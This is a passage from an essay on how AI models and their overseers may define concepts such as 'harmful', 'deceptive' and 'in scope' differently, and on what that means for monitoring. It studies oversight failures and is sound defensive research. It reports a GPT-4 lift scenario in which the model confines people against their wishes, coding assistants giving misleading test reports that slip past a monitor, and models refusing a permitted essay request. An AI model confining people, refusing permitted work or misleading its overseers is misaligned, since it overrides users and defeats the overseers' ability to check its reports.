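- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one learns that they must choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
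- **Fit the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Networks declined gradually on the same pieces, but researchers had selected the pieces for people. With pieces selected for the network, it failed suddenly too.

Many tests of concepts need the same kind of adjustment. A fair repeat of the insurance study would offer the answer "can't decide" to both people and models, or to neither. For a fairer comparison with text-only models, a new group of people could judge the names of the THINGS objects instead of the photographs.

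Adapting the task separately for the model and its overseers is riskier here than in vision research. If they judge different items, the researcher can no longer tell whether they would classify the same item differently. Changing the format of the question but keeping the same items is safer.

Adjustments like these can also confirm a difference. Firestone describes nine networks that could not reliably learn to tell whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Blurry human vision can't explain the gap, since people did better than the networks, and neither can the answer options, since both had the same two. The difference is therefore more likely to be deep. Researchers can also misread a result in the other direction, and *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) includes a case study of how a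 human point of view can bias the interpretation.

### When the overseers disagree

It is also unfair to hold a model to a standard that real people don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring a nonhuman system against an inflated picture of human competence. Ying and colleagues found a similar problem in nine common AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and social support. When 117 people answered a sample of the questions, they agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. One benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive.

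Even a correct average can mislead, because people who disagree with each other are often individually consistent. With about 100 people per word, Marti and colleagues found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. Adjusting for versions that the sample missed raises the highest estimate to about 50. For politicians, the chance that two people shared a version was only 13% to 33%. Inconsistent answers alone shouldn't produce these different versions, because the clustering method is weighted toward fewer clusters and accounts for how often people contradicted themselves.

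A second experiment used a different task and got similar results. A thousand people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the method found 6 to 11 versions for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

The paper also reports that agreement between people averaged 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%, and concludes that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. These figures can't be simple shares of matching answers. If a fraction $p$ of people choose one of two options, two random people match with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is never below one half, so a value of 33% would be impossible. The clusters are therefore better evidence of disagreement than the 50% average.

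To see what an average hides, suppose 20 overseers judge ten statements that are true but misleading. Twelve go by the speaker's intention and call all ten deceptive. Eight go by literal falsehood and call none deceptive. Model A also calls none deceptive. Model B always calls the same six deceptive and the other four not deceptive.

| | Agreement with the majority's verdicts | Average agreement with one overseer | Agreement with the closest overseer |
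|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Model B | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| A typical overseer | 60% | 49% | 100% |

(The last row compares each overseer with the other 19.)

Model A has the same concept as eight of the overseers, although it looks severely mismatched when compared with the majority. No overseer divides the statements as model B does, so if either model has a concept mismatch, it is model B. Model B nevertheless looks ordinary, because it calls 60% of the statements deceptive, exactly the overseers' average, and agrees with individual overseers slightly more than they agree with one another.

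An overseer should therefore compare the model's answers with the whole spread of people's answers. Ying and colleagues recommend measuring the distance between the two distributions. They add that a model imitating one person or group should be as consistent as that person or group. If 60% of people called each statement deceptive, a model that did so in a random 60% of runs would match the distribution for every statement but would not answer like any individual person.

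With a large panel, somebody may resemble the model by luck. To guard against this, the overseer can find the person closest to the model on half of the statements, then measure how well the two agree on the other half. The model falls outside the panel's spread if it agrees with its closest overseers clearly less than the overseers agree with their own closest peers.

Running one model many times cannot replace asking people. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) put the questions about animals and politicians to ten small open models. They tried to simulate 1,800 participants by giving the models an invented race, gender, home town, age and occupation. They also tried adding unrelated or scrambled sentences and making the models' output more random. No model came close to human diversity. Models trained further on preferences, a common way of making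 a model more helpful and less harmful, were generally less diverse than their counterparts without this training. These models are old, but until someone shows that newer ones do better, the spread of answers has to come from real overseers.

### The minimum evidence for a mismatch

An overseer should call a difference a concept mismatch only if all of these hold:

- The model and the overseers judged the same items, with the same instructions and the same possible answers.
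- The model's answers hold up across shuffled orders, several wordings and fresh sessions.
- A different kind of task shows the same difference. One of the tasks should be the work that the model will actually do.
- On new items, a specific rule predicts the model's answers better than the overseers' rule does, and better than random choice or a superficial cue.
- The model lies outside the spread of the overseers' own answers.

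Evidence from a probe would strengthen the case for a real mismatch, but it can't be required because overseers often have no access to a model's internal activity.

In the earlier example, the model passed most of the misleading truths among 20 new statements, which meets only part of the standard. The overseers used fresh sessions and found a rule that predicted the model's answers better than their own rule did. They would still need to reword the question, have the model screen some real reports, and check whether any overseers also pass misleading truths. If the model flags misleading reports when it screens them, the problem is with the card sort's question. If a third of the overseers pass the same statements as the model, the overseers need to settle their own disagreement before they correct the model.

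## Do models and overseers mean the same by words such as "harmful"?

Most research on models' concepts concerns concrete things such as birds and hammers. Researchers have much less often compared how models and people understand the words overseers use in instructions, such as "harmful", "honest" and "in scope". Many of the existing studies compare models only with one another, so they can show that models differ but not which of them, if any, shares the overseers' concept.

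Four studies from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how much agreement there is. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with those of two experts on whether each of 100 dialogues between a client and a counsellor was harmful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) asked six models whether a chatbot's replies were safe. Some replies gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, and others answered requests about violence or crime. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) had three models check replies against OpenAI's model spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) had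 people and two models label short claims about a sentence as stated in it, deducible from it, or wrong.

| Question | Who is compared | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dialogue harmful? | A model and two experts | 78–87% | 0.33–0.39 |
| Is this regulated advice safe? | Six models | 74% | −0.04 |
| Is this reply about violence or crime safe? | Six models | 92% | 0.60 |
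| Does this reply follow the spec? | Three models | 68–77% | 0.42 |
| Is this claim stated, deducible or wrong? | Two models and the majority of people | 56–75% | 0.25–0.46 |

In the last column, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. The raw percentages are higher because one label is often much more common than the others. The counselling dialogues all came from harmful categories, so chance would have produced agreement of between 64% and 80%. The model flagged over 91% of the dialogues that the experts called harmful, so where agreement was lowest, most of the disagreements were over dialogues that only the model called harmful.

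An agreement score near zero can come from a single model that applies a consistent but different definition of "safe", so the −0.04 for regulated advice doesn't mean that the six models answered at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all. If five models label every reply safe and a sixth labels 80% of them unsafe, pairs of models agree on 73% of replies on average, but the chance-corrected score is −0.15.

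### "Harmful" and "safe"

According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, among others, and even after someone has chosen one of these, it is often unclear whether a case counts. A model and an overseer may therefore have different kinds of harm in mind, or they may agree on the kind but disagree about which cases count.

People also disagree about what counts as harmful. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings to requests connected with self-harm, crime or harm to children, and lower ratings to those connected with psychological or social harm. They disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper part of the range, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often records in cases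 of self-harm. Their backgrounds and values alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, so a team of overseers can't easily guess which of its members will disagree.

Without any examples, GPT-4.1 missed people's ratings of requests by an average of 26 points on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with 39 for random guessing. Giving it the group's average ratings of 100 other requests barely helped, but giving it one person's own ratings of those requests cut its error for that person to 20 points. Part of the error therefore came from not knowing whose concept of harm to apply. WildGuard, a model trained to detect unsafe requests, missed by 40 points, which is no better than random guessing. However, the comparison puts WildGuard at a disadvantage because its yes-or-no verdicts can count only as 0 or 100.

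Agreement among models is no substitute for human ratings. *StereoTales* (2026) compared how harmful 23 models and people rated 1,580 stereotyped associations. The models typically agreed with one another more than people did, but whole model families differed from people in the same direction. Google's Gemini and Gemma models gave lower harm ratings than people for nearly every attribute, while several OpenAI models' ratings were close to or slightly above those of people. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* argues that agreement among models can be more troubling than disagreement, because it makes one defensible reading look like the only one.

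A model may also apply "safe" differently to the same content in different languages. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash called a reply unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, but called the English original safe even though it had no warning either. This is more an inconsistency than a concept mismatch, and an overseer who tested only in English would miss it.

### "Honest" and "deceptive"

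Researchers also define dishonesty differently. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, defines lying as stating something one believes is false, intending someone else to believe it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception more broadly, as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief one considers false.

The definition of lying in *The MASK Benchmark* does not cover "Every test I ran passed" in the eight-card example, because the assistant believes the statement. The broader definition counts it as deception if the assistant didn't mention the 39 tests it hadn't run so that the programmer would believe the site works. A model could therefore get a perfect score on a test of lying and still mislead its overseers.

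Models may also confuse honesty with accuracy. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined the reasons a Mistral model gave for its wrong judgments about whether texts were deceptive. The model often cited an honest tone, emotion or coherence when it mistook a deceptive text for a truthful one. The paper also concludes that language models tend to use factual accuracy as a stand-in for honesty. A model that did this would call "The site will be back by noon" deceptive if the estimate turned out wrong, and would accept the misleading claim about the tests. The evidence is limited because it comes only from the model's stated reasons.

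The study by De Santis and colleagues suggests that disagreement may also depend on the kind of sentence being judged. They used 30 sentences, half describing social situations and half shorter and more factual. Two older models, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, drew claims from each sentence and judged which of those claims the sentence supported. For the social sentences, Mistral rejected 22.5% of the claims that people also judged, while only 7% were rejected by a majority of people. For the factual sentences, there was no clear difference in how often people and models rejected claims. Different groups of people judged the two sets, so differences between the groups may explain some of the contrast.

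If current models are still this strict, it could affect how they judge honesty. A programmer who reads "Every test I ran passed" will probably infer that the assistant ran most of the tests. A model that doesn't accept this inference may not count the statement as creating a false belief, and so may not classify it as deceptive. It could then classify the statement differently from its overseers even if it defines "deceptive" exactly as they do.

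### Rules in a written policy

Zhang and colleagues examined cases where their three judges, models that evaluate other models' output, reached opposite verdicts on the same reply. They attribute most of these disagreements to different readings of the rules rather than to oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. OpenAI's o3 rated the reply as following the spec because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it as breaking the spec because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The disagreement over the misleading claim about the tests was much the same.

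In another case, a chatbot explained how a bank might assess loans. Claude accepted the reply as educational, but o3 objected that the reply lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Claude was more lenient than o3 here, even though it flagged 48% of the 5,000 replies overall, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. Adjusting for each judge's general strictness would therefore not remove the disagreement.

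The judges in that study had to interpret the whole spec at once, whereas *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested rules one at a time, using 56 adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Five openly available models judged real conversations against each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about universal equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened on more than 85%.

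Complete agreement among five judges is a demanding standard. If each judge independently gave the less common answer 13% of the time, at least one would disagree with the others on half of the cases. For that to happen on 85% of cases, each would have to give the less common answer about 32% of the time. The result for the 20 rules is therefore less alarming than it sounds, but the result for the two worst is serious. The five rules with the most disagreement also included one requiring a model to "clearly prefer human control", which matters directly for oversight.

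He and colleagues also tested whether models read rules broadly or narrowly. Each judge applied a rule first without guidance, then with an instruction to read it broadly, and then with an instruction to read it narrowly. When the broad and narrow readings led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one matched the judge's unguided verdict. All five models leaned towards broad readings overall, but most of them read a rule about being "ethical and moral" narrowly, so the overall tendency doesn't reliably show how models will read a particular word. That rule is about the closest this research comes to a general moral category, and the study compared the models only with each other.

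Interpreting "harm" broadly can itself be harmful. He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was running a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. When a couple who seemed unaware of a deadly virus outbreak asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety.

The surrounding rules can also change how a model interprets a word. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's spec. Each judge applied every rule alone, and then all 57 together. Depending on the judge, verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, and the judge nearly always found fewer violations when given all 57. In one conversation, a chatbot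 told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the full set.

Judges read some rules more leniently in the full set, including one about acting within an agreed scope of autonomy. This is rare evidence about the phrase "in scope", but without human verdicts it doesn't show which reading is right. People may also become more lenient when they read a whole policy, since "be concise" naturally applies a little less strictly alongside "be thorough".

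Liao and colleagues also report a broader measure, which is how often a judge's verdict on all the rules together contradicts its verdicts on each rule separately. This happened in 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of this rise is unavoidable, because a judge that wrongly found a violation in only 1% of its separate verdicts would find at least one in 44% of conversations when checking 57 rules. The comparison of individual rules is therefore better evidence that context changes how a judge reads a rule.

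A judge model may make little use of the criterion it is given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations about health, kept the chatbot's reply the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. A judge that applied the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 17% of the replies written by a Gemma model and 32% of those written by a Llama model. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. Still, an overseer should check that a judge applies its criterion before attributing a verdict to the judge's concept of "harmful".

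### The overseers' criteria also change

The overseers' concept, treated so far as fixed, may change while they judge cases. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), nine experienced developers graded GPT-3.5's attempts to pick out well-known people and things from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

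Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". They argue that it is partly unavoidable, because people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. One developer said, "it's hard to know until you see it." Another gave some outputs bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier ones, so consistent grades don't prove that someone's criteria haven't changed.

Grading also revealed differences between people who had seemed to agree. All nine had a rule against hashtags in the output. One took this to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. The software gave both people the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and matched only the second person's grades.

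Results from nine developers who worked for up to 40 minutes on a dull task are weak evidence about words such as "harmful". Drift could well be larger for moral words, where people have more to reconsider, or smaller, if they hold firmer views. Either way, the change from "all" to "most" suggests a risk that overseers will relax their criteria to fit what a model does, which would reduce their disagreement with it even though the model hadn't changed.

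*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses a method that can separate changes in raters' standards from changes in the quality of what they rate. The same people rated research ideas in two waves, and both waves included the same control idea. If someone's rating of the control rises from 5 to 6 while their ratings of the AI's ideas rise from 5 to 6.5, only half a point of the increase counts as improvement in the AI's ideas. Overseers can do the same by including a few old cases in each new batch.

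Criteria can also drift when a model writes them. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model drew criteria from pairs of answers and added more as new errors appeared, including demands for evidence and practicality that weren't in the human-written lists. An overseer who lets a model update the grading criteria may be measuring agreement with the model's concept instead of their own.

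### A test of "in scope"

Suppose a company wants a model to monitor an office assistant and flag any action "outside the scope of the task". The assistant's task is to book Dana a train to Leeds for Tuesday and a hotel for the night, for under £300. An overseer writes 24 cards, each describing something the assistant might do. Half are ordinary and half are borderline. Ten overseers sort the cards separately. The model sorts them in five fresh sessions, with the cards shuffled, and gives the same answers each time.

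| Kind of action | Cards | Example | Overseers who say "in scope" | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 8 | Buys the train ticket | 10 of 10 | In scope |
| Needed but not mentioned | 4 | Opens an account with the rail company | 9 of 10 | In scope |
| Unrequested extra | 4 | Adds the trip to Dana's calendar | 6 of 10 | In scope |
| Affects someone else | 4 | Moves a client's meeting that clashes with the train | 1 of 10 | In scope |
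| Unrelated | 4 | Reads Dana's bank statements | 0 of 10 | Out of scope |

The model's answers match the majority's on 20 of the 24 cards, which gives an ARI of 0.40. Its answer on unrequested extras is within the range of the overseers' answers, so the mismatch is probably over actions that affect someone else.

The overseer now writes new cases, ideally in pairs that differ in one respect, to find out which criteria the model uses. For example, moving Dana's lunch break and moving a client's meeting both help Dana catch the train, but only moving the meeting affects another person. Suppose that in all eight such pairs the overseers accept the action that affects only Dana and reject the other, while the model accepts both actions in seven. The model then seems to judge actions only by whether they help with the task, while the overseers also consider whether they affect someone else.

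The overseers may instead object to actions that are hard to undo, since a client's meeting is harder to move back than a lunch break. To tell the two rules apart, the overseers can add cases such as buying Dana a non-refundable ticket, which affects nobody else but can't be undone, and putting a short hold on a colleague's parking space, which affects someone else but is easy to undo.

Several of the problems described above call for checks of their own:

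- Have the model sort some of the cards with the scope rule alone and again with the whole policy, since the other rules may make it more lenient.
- Reverse the instruction, so that the model has to flag actions that are in scope, and see whether its verdicts reverse too.
- Have the overseers re-sort six of the original cards at the end, in case their own idea of scope has changed.

The rule should keep the overseers' own wording. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that short, concrete examples in grading criteria raised agreement between people and models by 3% to 4% on yes-or-no grades. Having a model expand the criteria lowered agreement by 15% to 20%, probably because the expansion changed what the criteria meant.

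### What a small set of cases can miss

The test found the problem with other people's meetings only because somebody thought to write cards about it. Random cases from the assistant's logs would not depend on anyone's imagination, but a small sample can easily contain none of the disputed type. If a share $p$ of all cases are of that type, the chance that $n$ random cases include none is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n.$$

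If 5% of cases are of the disputed type, a random sample of 34 cases, the median number of cards in the simulator studies, has a 17% chance of containing none of them ($0.95^{34} = 0.17$). A 95% chance of including at least one requires 59 cases, or 299 if only 1% of cases are of that type.

One disputed case is rarely enough, because the model's answer to it could be a one-off mistake. If disputed cases make up 5% of all cases, the overseer needs to sample 181 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least five. Even if a random sample of 34 cases includes no disputed ones, they could still plausibly make up as much as 8% of all cases.

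Few overseers want to sort hundreds of cards, so it makes sense to look for borderline cases. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, all five OpenAI models broke the spec in 1.1% of random scenarios, but in 5.1% of scenarios chosen because those models' replies differed widely. A reader would therefore go through about 91 random scenarios, on average, to find one such failure, but only about 20 of the chosen ones.

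But the 5.1% depends on how the researchers chose the scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Even the 1.1% doesn't measure this, because every scenario in the collection sets two values against each other. Li and colleagues also selected their requests, taking 64% from the three middle levels of harm and only 1% from each extreme. Their results show where people disagree, but not how often they disagree about the requests a chatbot normally receives. Likewise, in the test of "in scope", 4 of the 24 cards were of the disputed type because the overseer chose to write that many.

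Searching for borderline cases by looking for disagreement between models can also miss cases where the models all depart from the spec in the same way. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All the OpenAI models refused, although under the spec they should present views from any part of a spectrum of opinion.

To estimate how common a mismatch is, an overseer can combine a sample of actions found by a targeted search with a random sample of the rest. Suppose the assistant's logs contain 10,000 actions, and a search finds 300 that change something belonging to another person. The overseers and the model judge 50 random actions from these 300 and disagree on 40, which suggests about 240 disagreements among the 300. They also judge 50 random actions from the other 9,700 and disagree on none. The best estimate is therefore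 that they disagree on 2.4% of all actions. But finding no disagreements in 50 actions is compatible with a rate of nearly 6% among the 9,700, or about 560 more disagreements, so the true overall rate could be as high as 8%. If they judged 300 of the 9,700 instead of 50 and still disagreed on none, this upper limit would fall to about 3.4%.

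## What do concept mismatches mean for oversight?

If a monitor classifies 2% of an office assistant's actions differently than its overseers would, the mismatch may ruin the monitoring or make no difference, depending on which actions are misclassified and how the overseers use the monitor's classifications.

### Four ways a mismatch can defeat an overseer

A model can follow an instruction faithfully but interpret it differently from the person who gave it. Subramonyam and colleagues discuss a system that writes quiz questions from textbooks. Suppose a teacher gives it a passage on solar energy and asks for questions about the important ideas. The system writes a question about the form in which solar energy reaches Earth, but the teacher wanted students to explain how that energy drives the climate. Perhaps the system ranks ideas by how often a term appears, while the teacher looks for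 causes and effects. The question is correct and on topic, so a busy teacher may not notice the difference. A teacher who does notice may ask for something harder and get a question about a more obscure fact.

A model trained on correct labels can still learn a different concept from the one intended. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) mention an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow. All the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so the labels fitted either concept. The researchers who built the classifier chose these photographs deliberately, to test whether people would spot the flaw. Adding a few photographs of huskies in snow might have corrected the error, but adding more photographs of wolves in snow would not have.

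People can also misread an explanation or the label on a feature inside a model. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim warn in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that such a name encourages people to assume the model's concept is the same as the human one. Suppose an airline used the unit to find unhappy passengers. A polite letter about a lost wheelchair might get a positive score, and an employee who trusted the label would leave the letter until last.

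Finally, a monitor can count the wrong cases. Suppose a company's monitor counts deceptive reports by coding assistants, but treats only knowingly false statements as deceptive. In January, the assistants write 20 lies and 30 misleading truths, and the monitor reports 20 cases. The company retrains the assistants to lower this count. In March, they write 5 lies and 60 misleading truths. The monitor's count has fallen by 75%, while the number of deceptive reports has risen from 50 to 65. To discover this, someone would have to read a sample of the reports the monitor passed.

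### When a mismatch does no harm

Subramonyam and colleagues call agreement between two parties "task-sufficient" if their remaining differences don't affect the work. A small disagreement about a safety requirement can matter more than a large one about what a word brings to mind.

The wolf classifier would be adequate for an archive in which every wolf stands in snow and no other animal does. The office assistant that treats moving a client's meeting as acceptable is harmless in this respect if it can open only Dana's calendar. But both mismatches remain, and they start to matter when the archive adds huskies or the company gives the assistant access to other calendars. An overseer who decides to tolerate a mismatch should record the conditions that make it harmless and check again when they change.

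### What effective oversight requires

The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but those people may still miss problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. It judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

Their framework treats monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers collect clues until they have enough evidence to act. It sets three conditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention. One of its examples is a tool that looks for fresh bleeding in brain scans. Suppose that the tool also responds to harmless calcium deposits, which can look similar on a scan. This mismatch could undermine all five conditions:

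| Condition | How the mismatch could undermine it |
|---|---|
| The right information is available | The tool gives a probability of bleeding but doesn't show that calcium raised it |
| Overseers notice it | The false alarms fall on different shifts, so each looks like a one-off |
| Overseers interpret it correctly | A radiologist takes a high score as evidence of fresh blood |
| Overseers are able to act | The radiologist can overrule a report but has no authority to change the tool |
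| The available action deals with the risk | Correcting one report does nothing for the next patient |

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, where people look for patterns across many cases, which can lead to retraining. They add a third layer for compliance with rules and contracts. Concept mismatches mostly call for systemic oversight, because a single wrong output doesn't show where a category's boundary is. If a safety officer collects the reports that radiologists overruled, the calcium may become obvious.

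A concept mismatch can also coincide with a human overseer's inattention. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. Rane and colleagues attribute the death to the system having no concept of people crossing anywhere else. But US investigators also found that the human overseer in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone.

The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Its developers tried it on four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, by filling in a template for each. This exposed some weaknesses. In the hiring case, for example, two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. The developers did not measure whether using the framework reduces harm.

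### Do shared concepts have to come before shared values?

Rane and colleagues argue that AI systems must share people's concepts before they can share people's values. In their example, a young child may believe that a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult could both want fair shares and still argue about who got more.

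Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, make the argument formally. They use inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out what people want from what they do. The usual version assumes that people know how their surroundings work. The researchers instead infer two things together:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid \zeta)\;\propto\;P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T).$$

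Here $\zeta$ is the route someone takes, $R$ is how much they value each destination, and $\tilde T$ is their belief about which routes are possible.

In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Suppose an observer watches three trips. On the first, the bakery is on the street, and Alice goes there. On the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach only through an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and the observer initially considers either preference equally likely. If the observer assumes she knows about the unlocked building, the three trips make it 90% likely that she prefers fast food. If the observer thinks there is a 50% chance she doesn't know about it, the same trips make it 83% likely that she prefers the bakery.

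The researchers' simulations on simple grid maps showed the same pattern: the usual method gave a wrong answer with high confidence about someone who didn't know the shortcuts, while the joint method was right. The researchers then showed the routes to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% correctly identified the preferred destination, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and at 0.76 with the usual one, but each correlation rests on only four data points.

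The paper also gives an upper limit on how much worse an observer can do by ignoring the person's picture of the world:

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1 .$$

Here $T$ is how the world really works, and $\gamma$ is how much the next step's reward counts relative to this one's. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and no reward exceeds 1 in size, mistaking an open door for a wall gives a limit of 180. But two ways of behaving can then differ in value by at most 20, so the limit allows for serious errors without indicating how large they would be.

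These results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The successful observer knew that the building was open but allowed for the possibility that Alice didn't, so it did not share her picture of the city. It also inferred that picture and her preferences at the same time. An AI system may therefore need only to work out which concepts people are using and act on that knowledge. A monitor with an unusual concept of deception could serve its overseers well if it reliably predicted which reports they would call deceptive and flagged those.

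A direct test would compare two groups of models that had the same training on values. One group would classify cases as their overseers do, and the other would classify them differently but predict the overseers' verdicts accurately. If only the first group behaved well in new situations, the stronger claim, that models need to share their overseers' concepts, would look right. If both groups behaved equally well, accurate prediction would be enough.

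### Will capable systems converge on human concepts?

Concept mismatches might also disappear without much effort. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, sets out the hypothesis that a small amount of information about most things is enough to predict their effects at a distance, and that people's concepts capture this information. If so, many kinds of learner should arrive at roughly the same concepts. A reader's comment on the post distinguishes this from the weaker claim that such concepts are useful. Several different sets of concepts could be useful, and a model might learn one that isn't ours.

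Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one party's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. They assume that both parties make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each party's concepts fully explain how the two are related. The guarantee holds if a concept $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

$$X_1\perp X_2\mid\Lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0 .$$

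The first condition means that once you know $\Lambda$, neither observation tells you anything more about the other. The second means that you can determine $\Lambda$ from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. You can work it out from any large enough portion of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one portion tell you nothing about a distant one.

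The second condition is necessary because the other party might use no general concept and just remember $X_1$ in full detail. The concept can be recovered from that memory only if $X_1$ determines it. The theorem also covers concepts that meet the conditions approximately, but the guarantee is then approximate too.

"Bird" probably comes close to meeting the theorem's condition, since either a song or a feather is usually enough to identify one. "Deceptive" is less likely to meet it. Let $X_1$ be the statement "Every test I ran passed" and $X_2$ the log showing that the assistant ran one test out of forty. Neither alone establishes that the statement is misleading, so the guarantee doesn't apply to this pair of observations. A translation may still exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one for the kind of word that overseers most need to share.

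The best evidence for convergence would come from systems that learned without human words or labels and still drew the same boundaries between concepts as people do, including in difficult cases. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from its internal activity. Similar findings in language models are weaker evidence because they learned from human writing.

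Mismatches that persisted or grew as systems became more capable would count against the hypothesis. Image models provide some such evidence, since larger networks did not agree more with people and no dimension was close to universal. But those networks may not be capable enough to test a claim about capable learners. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, because people can't yet have concepts for skills they lack.

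### Translating what a model knows

If models don't converge on our concepts, someone has to translate between their concepts and ours. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may have information that amounts to "the diamond is gone", but hold it in terms of its own ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world. That ontology may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a diamond.

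One could train a "reporter" to answer questions using the system's internal activity, rewarding the answers that people judge correct. A reporter that translates the system's internal representation of what happened would earn full reward, but so would one that predicts what a person looking at the camera footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading, and in those cases people can't tell which answer to reward.

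A model that sorts cards exactly as its overseers do may only be predicting their answers. Adding more cards that the overseers can judge correctly won't show whether it is. Researchers need cases in which they know the truth but human judges, given their usual evidence, get it wrong. For example, they could plant faults that reviewers normally miss in a website, then ask the model whether the site works. Correct answers would be evidence that the model was translating what it knows into human terms, while answers that repeated the reviewers' mistakes would suggest that it was predicting people.

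The forum post *AI alignment* points out that the natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, would limit how hard this translation can be. The problem is hardest when a model's ontology has little in common with ours.

### Concepts that people don't have

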